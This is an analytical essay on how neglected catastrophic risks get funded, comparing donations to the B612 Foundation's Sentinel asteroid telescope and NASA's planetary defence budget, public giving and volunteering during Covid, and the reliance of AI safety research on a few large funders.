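In June 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian charity led by former astronauts and NASA astronomers, announced plans for a space telescope called Sentinel. It would circle the Sun in an orbit similar to that of Venus and look outwards, away from the Sun's glare, to detect the heat that asteroids give off. The foundation expected it to find half a million asteroids in five and a half years.

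Ed Lu, the former astronaut who ran the foundation, told reporters it would raise the money the way museums and concert halls do. He was speaking in a San Francisco museum that had cost $500 million, and he expected Sentinel to cost much less. The Space Review's *A private effort to watch the skies* reports that he wanted a mix of donors "from small to large", so that as many people as possible would feel they owned part of the mission. With government budgets tight, Lu thought building the telescope would be easier than persuading the government to build it.

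NASA agreed to let Sentinel use its deep-space antennas and to help with the analysis. Scientific American put the value of this help at roughly $30 million. Neither side would pay the other, and B612 had to meet a series of deadlines, ending with a launch in December 2016.

The foundation estimated the cost at $450 million and aimed to raise $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. SpaceNews found in tax filings that the foundation had spent more than $1.5 million of the 2013 money, partly on consultants and two salaried employees.

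At the 2013 rate, B612 would have needed about 280 years to pay for the telescope, even with no other expenses. At its own target of $40 million a year, it would still have needed 11 years, so it was presumably counting on some very large gifts later.

The published totals do not separate small gifts from large ones, and a spokeswoman declined to tell SpaceNews how much Sentinel had raised. If every dollar the foundation received in 2013 had come from people who gave $50, it would have had 32,000 donors. The real number of small donors was probably much lower.

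B612 missed the deadlines for both of its design reviews, and NASA ended the agreement in August 2015. By then NASA had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on it. The foundation promised to carry on but never launched Sentinel.

### The meteor over Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013, eight months after B612 announced Sentinel, a meteor about 18 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows, damaged buildings and injured more than 1,000 people.

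The foundation's income for 2013 was only $400,000 higher than for 2012, though donations should have surged after the meteor if people ignore asteroids because they cannot remember one doing any harm. Even that rise may have had nothing to do with the meteor, because the campaign had run for only half of 2012.

This is evidence against Wiener's view that a lack of examples holds people back, but there are reasons not to give it too much weight. Sentinel's designers wanted it to find asteroids of 140 metres or more, along with many as small as 30 metres, so it would probably have missed the smaller one that hit Chelyabinsk. Donors who asked whether the telescope would have given any warning could not have been told that it would. The explosion also happened far from most American donors, and some people may have been reassured that an asteroid could strike a city and cause little damage beyond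 broken glass.

### Who was supposed to pay

A museum campaign usually raises most of its money from a few rich people, although many others give small amounts. Funding the Sentinel telescope through $50 gifts alone would have taken nine million of them. M+R found that nonprofits typically spend $106 on Meta advertising for each donation. At that rate, attracting nine million gifts would have cost more than $950 million, about twice the price of the telescope.

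So Sentinel needed wealthy patrons, and they did not pay for it either. This is hard to explain by factors that apply only to the general public. Whatever put off small donors may also have put off wealthy ones.

One likely reason is that donors to a museum can visit it, take their friends and see their name over the door. Rich Americans have paid for telescopes on the ground since the nineteenth century, and the Lick, Yerkes and Keck observatories all bear their patrons' names. B612 could have put a donor's name on Sentinel too, but nobody could have visited it in space.

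Another problem is that a partly funded telescope finds no asteroids. A $20 gift to a food bank buys $20 worth of food whatever anyone else gives, but $20 for Sentinel would achieve nothing unless other people gave hundreds of millions more. As Sentinel missed more deadlines, donors had less reason to expect the rest of the money to come.

Small donors did help to save the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in California used to listen for signals from other civilisations. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for the first stage. The array's designers planned 350 dishes, but few other large donors came forward, and it had 42 in 2012. When the array lost its university support and shut down in 2011, an appeal for smaller gifts raised over $200,000 to restart it. Those donors were saving something that already existed, and the sum needed was small enough for them to raise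 together.

Some people may have thought that Sentinel was unnecessary. *Asteroid Hunter to Be First Private Deep-Space Mission?* (Handwerk, 2012) quotes the astronomer Ed Beshore, who had run one of NASA's main asteroid surveys. Beshore thought telescopes on the ground could do the job for much less money. They might need 40 years or more, but he thought the delay was unlikely to matter. He had no objection to private donors who wanted faster results, but he didn't think Sentinel would be a good use of scarce public money for science.

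B612 did ask the public for money, which most organisations in these fields had not done. But a charity with two employees cannot have asked very many people, and a campaign with more staff and a cheaper project might have done well.

### How NASA got its money

In 2013, B612 took in $1.6 million, while NASA spent $20.5 million on the search for asteroids. Within six years, NASA's budget for this work was more than seven times as large.

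| Fiscal year | NASA's spending on asteroid defence | What lay behind the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | No increase yet |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a spacecraft to test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid |

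The reasons in the table are Dreier's, and only the last has much to do with protecting people. He points out that the case for the search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005. But by 2010 NASA needed to find asteroids for its astronauts to visit, and it gave this in its budget requests as a reason for spending more. NASA later dropped both plans, but the search kept its funding.

The Chelyabinsk meteor probably did not cause the increase in 2014, because the White House had settled on that figure before the meteor struck. Impacts and close passes have tended to produce new laws and studies, but not the money to carry them out.

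Congress began to fund DART in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects that local politics explains the sudden interest, because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART was finishing another spacecraft and had no other planetary mission to follow it. In September 2022, DART hit an asteroid called Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger asteroid, in the first test of a way to deflect one.

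Dreier infers motives from timing and the wording of budget documents, and he acknowledges that a 2010 National Research Council report had also made a scientific case for more money. But he works for the Planetary Society, which lobbies for this spending, so he has little reason to understate how much fear of asteroids mattered.

Sentinel may have delayed a publicly funded telescope. When Congress pressed NASA's administrator about asteroids in 2013, he replied that B612 was "doing what we need to do". Some scientists feared that NASA would not pay for NEOCam, a rival design first proposed in 2006, as long as Sentinel seemed likely to fly. This would be an unusual case of crowding out, in which a private promise discouraged public spending.

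The effect was probably small, however. A month after NASA ended its agreement with B612, it chose NEOCam as one of five proposals for further study, but never picked it as a winner. NEOCam, a telescope meant mainly to protect people, did badly in competition with missions designed purely for science. It moved forward only after asteroid defence had its own budget.

### A brief alarm and a slow telescope

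NEOCam, now called NEO Surveyor, will do much the same job as Sentinel. Its estimated cost is $1.6 billion, more than three times what B612 hoped to spend. The two designs differ, but the gap suggests that Sentinel might not have been built even if donors had met B612's target in full.

The need for one got some publicity in January 2025, when NASA calculated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. A risk that high required NASA to notify other parts of the government and the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had cut the risk to almost nothing, so any charity that wanted to use the scare to raise money had about a month to do it.

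Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* connects the scare to a hearing in the House of Representatives that spring, where members of both parties supported asteroid defence. But NASA had already committed to NEO Surveyor in 2022, so the asteroid cannot explain that decision.

By then, a shortage of money had delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. Congress added $50 million for 2023, more than 30 times B612's income in its best reported year, but this was not enough to restore the earlier date. The project has since made up some of the lost time, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

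GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the office that audits federal spending for Congress, found the project within budget and on schedule but short of reserves. Faulty detectors and delays at a new test facility had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. Engineers had also discovered that the telescope might have to observe each asteroid three times instead of twice to track its orbit well enough.

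The White House proposed in April 2026 to cut NASA's science budget by 46%, but it kept the NEO Surveyor telescope. Concern about asteroids may not be the reason, because other science missions close to launch also kept their money, as Dreier (2026) observes in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. A House committee approved $283.7 million for the telescope, or about 83 cents per American, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists. The budget was still unsettled in mid-November, when Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that senators also wanted to reject the deep cuts.

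Despite this spending, NASA has not yet met the goal Congress set in 2005. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that about 45% of 140-metre asteroids had been found by April 2025, up from 24% in 2014. NEO Surveyor should raise the share to 90%, but only after 10 to 12 years of operation. The report also found that the office in charge of asteroid defence had only one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor.

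### Popular in surveys

Asteroid defence is one of the most popular things NASA does. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for the agency.

Six in ten American adults is about 155 million people. Assuming that opinion was similar ten years earlier, if one in a thousand of them had sent B612 $25, it would have raised $3.9 million, more than twice the total it received in 2013.

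The survey makes it unlikely that indifference to asteroids kept these people from giving, but it cannot show what did. They may have expected NASA to pay, and most of them had probably never heard of B612.

### Members and amateurs

The Planetary Society is the best evidence that people will pay for asteroid defence. The astronomer Carl Sagan and two colleagues founded it in 1980, and it still depends on members and donors. Protecting the Earth from asteroids is one of its three main activities, and it invites people to donate and become a "Planetary Defender".

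But its members also support space exploration and the search for life, and many may have joined for those. A person who loves pictures of Saturn can end up paying for asteroid defence without choosing it over a food bank. B612 had only asteroid defence to offer. Fundraisers might find more supporters for a frightening cause by making it part of an enjoyable one.

The Society spends some of its money on small grants to amateur observers. After an asteroid is found, astronomers need repeated observations to work out where it is going, and skilled amateurs can make some of them. NASA's inspectors expect NEO Surveyor and another new observatory to create much more of this work, although many of the asteroids may be too faint for amateur telescopes.

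People without a telescope can help with asteroid defence by searching images online. A camera photographs the same patch of sky several times, and volunteers look for a dot that moves while the stars stay still. The work takes little training. It probably appeals most to people who already like astronomy, and they may enjoy it whether or not it makes anyone safer.

Other volunteers try to influence government spending. In 2026, 136 of the Society's members travelled to Washington to lobby Congress, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate* (2026). The group had earlier joined the National Space Society, another membership organisation, in opposing a $130 million cut to NEO Surveyor. It is hard to know how much difference this lobbying made, especially if Dreier is right that astronauts and jobs mattered more. But small donors who want a space telescope are more likely to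 get one by lobbying Congress than by helping to pay for it.

### What taxes solved

Funding the work through taxes prevented free-riding. It also removed the doubt about whether enough other people would contribute, which had made a gift to Sentinel look pointless. The cost for 2027 is 83 cents per person, far less than the smallest gift most charities would request.

But taxes help only once a government decides to spend the money. Congress had the power to tax in 2005, and most Americans would probably have approved, yet the asteroid search had little funding until it became useful to the astronaut programme and to a laboratory in Maryland. Politicians had little to gain from preventing an impact that voters did not expect, much as Healy and Malhotra found with spending on disaster preparedness. Asteroid defence got its funding once it offered politicians other benefits as well. That support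 may not last. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports that the agency expects its spending on asteroid defence to fall sharply after 2027 and has not planned another mission to find or deflect asteroids once NEO Surveyor is in space.

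## Pandemic preparedness: money arrives with the disaster

Researchers can compare what people give before a pandemic with what they give during one. They cannot do this for asteroid impacts, because no major impact has happened in living memory. A virus that may emerge in ten years and one already filling hospitals do the same kind of harm, so the comparison shows how much a disaster's arrival affects giving.

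### A few patrons and a forgetful Congress

Before 2020 very few private funders paid for work on future pandemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, ran a programme on biological threats. The Gates Foundation paid for vaccine research. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted $16 million to a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University in 2017. None of this work depended on small gifts.

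The largest new organisation was founded in response to the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Scientists had designed a promising vaccine years earlier, but nobody had paid to finish testing it. In January 2017, governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines that would earn manufacturers too little profit. Its first $460 million came from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British foundation that supports medical research.

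Public health experts call the usual pattern of government spending a cycle of panic and neglect. Congress approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. When the Zika virus spread in early 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion, and Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime, his officials fought Zika with more than $500 million left over from Ebola, some of it meant to help other countries prevent the next outbreak. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the main federal grant for state and local preparedness rose above $900 million a year, but by 2020 it had fallen to about $675 million. Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness, which may help explain the neglect.

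### Six hundred thousand donors

When Covid-19 began to spread, the World Health Organization (WHO) had no way to take money from ordinary people. On 13 March 2020, it launched the Solidarity Response Fund with two foundations that could process their donations. The totals below come from the WHO Foundation's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund Final Report*.

| Date | Donors so far | Raised so far |
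|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | more than 200,000 | over $100 million |
| 18 April 2020 | about 270,000 | over $200 million |
| 31 March 2021 | over 662,000 | over $243 million |
| 31 December 2021 | 675,700 | $256.2 million |

Nearly all of these donors were individuals, but individuals did not give most of the money. *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund Joint Evaluation* (Crump, Blight et al., 2021) lists $30.4 million from online donation platforms and workplace giving schemes, about an eighth of the total. That figure leaves out small gifts through some of the fund's partners abroad, so the public's share was probably somewhat higher. Other partners dealt mainly with large donors. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation received 32.3 million francs from only 3,850 donors, an average of about 8,400 francs.

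The table also suggests that the large donors gave first. The 270,000 donors who had given by 18 April 2020 contributed about $740 each on average, because the total included gifts from more than 100 companies and organisations. Over the following year, about 390,000 more donors gave about $43 million, an average of $110 each.

Even $30 million is a lot for the public to give to a UN agency it had never been able to fund before, and it is 19 times what the B612 Foundation raised from all its donors in 2013. The appeal was also far bigger than B612's, with support from more than 250 celebrities. A tweet by Taylor Swift sent so many people to the fund's website that it crashed. According to the UN Foundation, which ran much of the campaign, one YouTube star raised over $660,000 from his fans in a 12-hour broadcast for the fund and other Covid causes.

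Giving also jumped when President Trump announced in mid-April 2020 that the United States would stop funding the WHO. Crump and colleagues report that the fund's website took in over $4.5 million that evening, about three times the usual amount. The theory of crowding out predicts such a rise when a government withdraws, but the donors replaced only about 1% of the annual US contribution. Many of them may have given because they were angry with the president or had learned from the news that the fund existed.

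### Almost all of it went to the emergency

The fund gave $10 million, less than 4% of what it raised, to CEPI, which used it to develop Covid vaccines. Most of the rest went to protective equipment, tests, and helping poor countries and refugees cope with the disease. Although the fund's purpose was to respond to Covid, some of what it paid for will be useful again. For instance, it paid to train emergency medical teams and to start building a phone app that gives health workers treatment guidance in any emergency.

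The fund pooled all gifts and a committee of WHO officials chose this split, so a donor who cared only about the next pandemic could not have earmarked a gift for it. The totals therefore show that people will give during a pandemic, but not that they would have refused to pay for preparedness.

Other disaster giving follows the same pattern. Candid and the Center for Disaster Philanthropy, two American organisations that classify disaster grants by purpose, have repeatedly found that far more money goes to relief than to preparedness. Most of these grants come from foundations and companies, which employ people to think about where money does the most good, so the preference for relief is evidently not limited to small donors.

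### Volunteers with computers

Folding@home volunteers install a program that uses their computers' spare capacity to simulate how proteins move, which can reveal places where a drug might attach. Scientists had run the project since 2000, mostly to study diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. In early 2020 they turned to the coronavirus and asked for more help. *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer* (Strait, 2020) reports that about four months later the number of volunteers had increased a hundredfold and over 4 million computers were taking part. The resulting scientific paper, *SARS-CoV-2 simulations go exascale to predict dramatic spike opening and cryptic pockets* (2021), credits over a million people with creating the first computer able to perform a billion billion calculations a second, which simulated a tenth of a second of the viral proteins'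 movement.

The volunteers' task had not changed in twenty years. It took no skill, cost little more than electricity, and was open to anyone with a computer, yet 99% of the volunteers joined only after the pandemic began. A lack of ways to help therefore cannot explain why so few had joined before. The project did not show them a victim either, only a wriggling protein on the screen, and any drug would probably arrive too late for the patients then in hospital.

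The project asked for new volunteers when it changed its subject, so publicity must account for some of the growth. Lockdowns also left many people at home with powerful gaming computers.

### Volunteers for infection

In a human challenge trial, researchers give people an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This takes fewer participants and less time than vaccinating thousands of people and waiting to see who catches the disease. In April 2020, when Covid had no reliable treatment, a new group called 1Day Sooner began signing up people willing to join challenge trials for it. Nearly 1,500 people had signed up when Scientific American published *Hundreds of People Volunteer to Be Infected with Coronavirus*. By the time the first British trials were under way, nearly 40,000 had, according to 1Day Sooner's *Mission, Goals & Principles*.

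For *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials*, Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,911 potential volunteers. Each chose their top three reasons for volunteering from a list of ten that included the six below.

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| To help others and perhaps save lives | 95.9% |
| To contribute to the progress of medicine | 79.2% |
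| Feeling helpless, and wanting to do something positive | 46.6% |
| Likely to catch Covid anyway | 14.8% |
| To be sure of critical care if infected | 8.2% |
| Payment | 4.1% |

People like to give noble reasons in surveys, and only a quarter of those invited responded. Signing up also required no sacrifice, and some would surely have backed out on the day. But the volunteers were better paid and better educated than a comparison group of Americans, so few of them can have needed the money. In interviews for the *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, British adults who were willing to be infected gave similar reasons and some less serious ones; one thought it would make a great story to tell.

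These offers are hard to reconcile with free-riding, because a faster vaccine would have protected everyone, including people who risked nothing, while each volunteer would have borne all the danger of taking part. The volunteers also could not identify anyone they would save. The beneficiaries were statistical in Schelling's sense, the many unknown people who would die if the vaccine came a month later.

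1Day Sooner also had a rich funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it $600,000 for general support, or about $15 for each person who signed up. The grant paid for staff to recruit the public and speak on its behalf. An organisation can evidently have both a large funder and many volunteers, at least when the funder pays for organising and the volunteers give something other than money.

Hardly any of the volunteers took part. Ethical objections delayed the trials, and when British researchers ran the first one in 2021, they gave the virus to only 36 people. By then, conventional trials had shown that several vaccines worked.

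### More helpers than work

The British government had the same difficulty with volunteers for much safer work. In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) asked for 250,000 people to deliver food and medicine to those who had to stay at home, drive them to appointments and phone people who were lonely. According to NHS England's *Volunteers are vital for the future of the NHS*, three quarters of a million applied within 48 hours, and the NHS accepted nearly 600,000.

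About 460,000 of the volunteers accepted at least one task in the first two years. Together they completed 2.2 million tasks, an average of fewer than five each. NHS England's *NHS volunteer responders*, a survey of 11,107 volunteers, found that 9% had never been offered a task. Among those who had stopped and gave a reason, 29% said there was nothing suitable in their area and 27% said they no longer had time.

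Volunteers could have done almost any of these tasks in an ordinary winter, when many people are housebound or lonely, but the NHS had never asked for help on this scale. This is good evidence for the fourth explanation, though only for relief work. A volunteer who carries a neighbour's shopping can see who they are helping, and no similar errand makes the next pandemic less likely.

### What became of them

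In March 2021, a year after the Solidarity Response Fund opened, the WHO appealed for more donations. More than 661,000 donors had contributed by then, according to WHO's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund marks first anniversary and appeals for continued support*. Fewer than 15,000 new donors contributed before the fund closed that December, even though governments reported about 3.5 million Covid deaths in 2021, nearly twice as many as in 2020.

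Donations fell in the second year even though there was more visible suffering than in the first, which suggests that visible suffering was not what brought in donors. Crump and colleagues attribute the decline to several things, including news coverage that had moved on to other subjects and a change in who ran the fund, after which some partners felt neglected. Vaccines had also arrived in rich countries, where many of the donors lived, so the danger to them was receding even as it grew elsewhere.

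The NHS tried to keep its volunteers by relaunching the scheme in autumn 2022, partly as a reserve for future emergencies. By June 2025 the new version had 48,078 registered volunteers who had passed an identity check, according to health minister Karin Smyth's written answer to Parliament (Smyth (2025), in *NHS and Social Services*). That is about 8% of the number accepted in 2020.

The government had by then closed the scheme. In the Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), Smyth said that it had worked well in a crisis but was no longer the most cost-effective way to use volunteers, and that they could register on a new recruitment website. She may have been right about the cost, but a reserve always looks like poor value between emergencies, when it is little used. An opposition MP complained that the NHS would lose what it had learned about running such a scheme, and it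 might have to relearn some of it.

1Day Sooner survived by changing its work. It now campaigns on other infectious diseases, helps researchers run trials with healthy volunteers, and promotes ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, which would help against almost any airborne pandemic. It has not grown much as a mass movement. Nearly 40,000 people had signed up by early 2021, and its page *Ending Infectious Diseases, One Day Sooner*, updated in late 2025 or later, gives the total since 2020 as over 40,000.

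### The attempt to make the money last

Guarding Against Pandemics tried to use the alarm over COVID-19 in 2020 to secure permanent US funding for pandemic preparedness. It lobbied Congress and supported sympathetic candidates. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran the group. Its main backer was his brother Sam, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Conditions in 2021 strongly favored funding for pandemic prevention. Covid was still killing more than a thousand Americans on many days, and 69% of the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed that year wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief. President Biden proposed $30 billion over four years to prevent future pandemics. Congress cut the sum during months of negotiation, and the bill containing what was left did not pass the Senate. In 2022 Biden asked for $88 billion over five years, and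 Congress did not approve that either. It had meanwhile approved about $4.6 trillion for the response to Covid and its economic effects. The original $30 billion would have increased that total by less than 1%.

Voters who approve of prevention in a survey do not necessarily call a senator when it is cut. Other parts of Biden's bill, such as child care and clean energy, had unions, companies and membership groups to defend them. Guarding Against Pandemics had lobbyists, but no large membership to keep it going when it lost its patron in the collapse of FTX in November 2022.

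A mass movement might have failed too, because the whole bill fell one vote short in an evenly divided Senate, and many popular policies were lost with it. But preparedness was among the easier things to cut while the bill was still being negotiated, which suggests that few legislators expected cutting it to hurt them politically.

### Back to neglect

International funding followed a similar course. In 2022 the World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained health workers. Governments and a few foundations initially gave it about $2 billion. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparedness needed over $10 billion a year in additional international money.

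At a summit in March 2022, two years into the Covid pandemic, CEPI asked for $3.5 billion and raised just over $1.5 billion, according to Devex, a news service on aid and development. CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, called this a partial down payment because several governments were not yet ready to announce their pledges. The amount raised was over three times what CEPI had started with in 2017. Covid did bring in money for preventing the next pandemic, but the money came from governments and foundations, and it was less than half of what CEPI wanted, even though the danger was obvious to everyone.

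Governments then cut funding. In March 2025 the American health department moved to cancel about $11 billion in Covid-era grants, much of which state and local health departments were using to track disease. In August it ended 22 projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. It also stopped funding Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, while Britain and Norway reduced their pledges. The Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* puts Gavi's funding for 2026 to 2030 at a little over $9 billion, against a target of $11.9 billion.

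In 2026 CEPI was again raising money, for the five years from 2027. It needs $3.6 billion and had $1.1 billion when it launched its appeal, some of it carried over from earlier grants, according to Devex. In May the European Union pledged €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million (CEPI 2026). Norway followed in September with $106 million and Britain with up to $134 million, according to a later CEPI statement. Those four pledges cover less than a seventh of the $2.5 billion CEPI lacked at the launch.

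The pledges came during another disaster, an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo of a type of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. By 13 September it had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026), a government statement, puts Britain's spending on disease surveillance and front-line health services in the Ebola response at £78 million. By comparison, the money for CEPI comes to at most £20 million a year, and some of it will go towards Ebola vaccines. The same statement supports a World Bank plan to release money for vaccines and treatments when the first warning signs appear. That would be an improvement, but the money would still depend on an outbreak.

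At a conference in October 2026, some health officials and drug company executives urged governments to call pandemic preparedness "biodefence" and treat it as part of national security rather than as health policy, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*. NASA's search for asteroids got its money in much the same way, by becoming useful to people with other goals.

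### Victims, nearness or something to do

In March 2020, nearly every obstacle to giving disappeared within a few weeks. Television showed crowded hospital wards, the disease threatened viewers' own parents, and organisations that had never approached the public offered people a donation page or an errand to run. Millions of people were also stuck at home. The surge in donations and volunteering shows that the public will give money and time on a large scale to fight a pandemic. Because these changes came together, we can't tell from the surge alone which of them caused it, but some of the details help.

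Visible victims seem to be the least important factor. Folding@home and 1Day Sooner recruited volunteers without victims to show, and the Solidarity Response Fund lost its donors while deaths were rising. News coverage of victims may have drawn support in 2020 without the organisations having to show any themselves, but that coverage continued in 2021.

Having a specific task to do clearly helped, since nobody could give to the WHO until it had a way to accept the money. But a task alone was not enough to attract people. Folding@home had offered one for two decades before the pandemic, and the relaunched NHS scheme kept offering tasks after most people had lost interest.

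The nearness of the danger best explains when people volunteered and gave. They started when the danger reached them and stopped as they got used to it or were vaccinated. But if nearness were all that mattered, some of the money should have gone to preventing the next pandemic while people still remembered this one. Some government money did. Nobody knows whether small donors would have given too, because there was no large appeal for prevention.

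Signing up comforted the volunteers who said they felt helpless at a frightening time. A donor who gives to pandemic preparedness in a quiet year has no such fear to relieve, so giving doesn't bring the same comfort, however good the cause.

The Solidarity Response Fund's 675,700 donors would have been the obvious people to ask for money to prevent the next pandemic. If the WHO had asked each of them for $20 a year and 11.3% had agreed, the share of new donors that American charities typically keep, they would have given about $1.5 million a year. CEPI needs $720 million a year, so this would have made almost no difference to its vaccines, but it could have kept a small lobbying group running after the group's funder went bankrupt.

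## How AI safety came to depend on a few funders

A few rich men and a few hundred readers of online essays paid for most of the earliest work on AI risk, which had no foundation or government funding. Much larger sums began to arrive in about 2015. Some organisations kept asking individuals for money after that, so their financial accounts give some evidence on whether rich funders drive other donors away.

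### Thiel, Tallinn and the readers of a blog

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of machines as capable as people. In 2005, as Campos and Schiff recount, the institute shifted its focus to the danger such machines might pose, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, which aimed to build such machines, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

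For *SIAI* (2011), a supporter of the institute read its tax filings, expecting to find many small donors, but found that a few large ones had given most of the money. In 2007, three people, including Thiel, gave $323,000.

In February 2011, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff (Karnofsky 2011). The institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel, and had no immediate plans for more. Karnofsky agreed that AI could be an existential risk but doubted that the institute had the right team. To reassure him, the staff mentioned the support of Thiel and of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Karnofsky replied that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. A rich donor's name already served as a recommendation, much as the Gates Foundation's did in Karlan and List's letters. Karnofsky later helped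 found Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder.

Rich donors also encouraged smaller ones by matching their gifts. Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched the $125,000 that MIRI raised from its supporters for its work in 2011. A second matching challenge of the same size reached its goal two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011).

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), which covers the year to March 2014, gives the clearest split between large and small gifts. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $525,000 in XRP, Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000. All other individuals and the employers who matched their gifts gave $690,000 in total. Three men therefore gave 56% of the donations, and some of the remaining gifts were also worth thousands of dollars.

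MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 how they had come across it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 had read Yudkowsky's blog posts and four had read his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with such ideas. It decided to steer newcomers towards communities that discussed these ideas rather than ask for money straight away.

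Because of this decision, MIRI did not ask most of the public for donations, as the fourth explanation would predict, but it made the decision after finding that outsiders seldom gave. The first two explanations don't easily account for the donors it did have. Long essays had persuaded them to give money to prevent a disaster that had no visible victims and that most people at the time thought remote or impossible.

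### From Musk to Open Philanthropy

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). That was more than six times what MIRI had raised in the year to March 2014. By July the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the grant programme.

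Open Philanthropy soon became the main grantmaker. By rough estimates, the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, were spending about $40 million a year on AI safety, much of it from Open Philanthropy.

A second very large funder appeared in February 2022, when the FTX foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the main backer of Guarding Against Pandemics, opened a Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and similar causes. Bankman-Fried's fortune was then worth about $24 billion on paper. Someone who earns $85,000 and gives away a tenth of it for 40 years contributes $340,000, so it would take about 70,000 such people to match his fortune. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, unable to keep its promises to some grantees,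 whereas funding from 70,000 separate donors would not have collapsed all at once.

Estimates of later funding differ widely. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2024 at $63.6 million, followed by $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations. But *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Open Philanthropy published shortly before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, implies that AI safety received about $450 million to $750 million in philanthropy in 2024. It estimates that climate philanthropy, which it puts at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large.

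Part of the gap between the estimates must come from definitions, since a count of published grants labeled AI safety will miss private grants and much work on policy and security. If the higher estimate is right, some of the field's apparent growth since 2024 comes only from better counting.

### Eleven funders in 2026

Estimates compiled in August 2026 give the following picture, in millions of dollars.

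| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess, from a plan to give $1 billion to all its causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of a planned range |
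| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Middle of a planned range |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | Yearly average of money raised, used for both years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | January to June, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Planned tenfold increase |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 | One rough figure, used for both years |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | |

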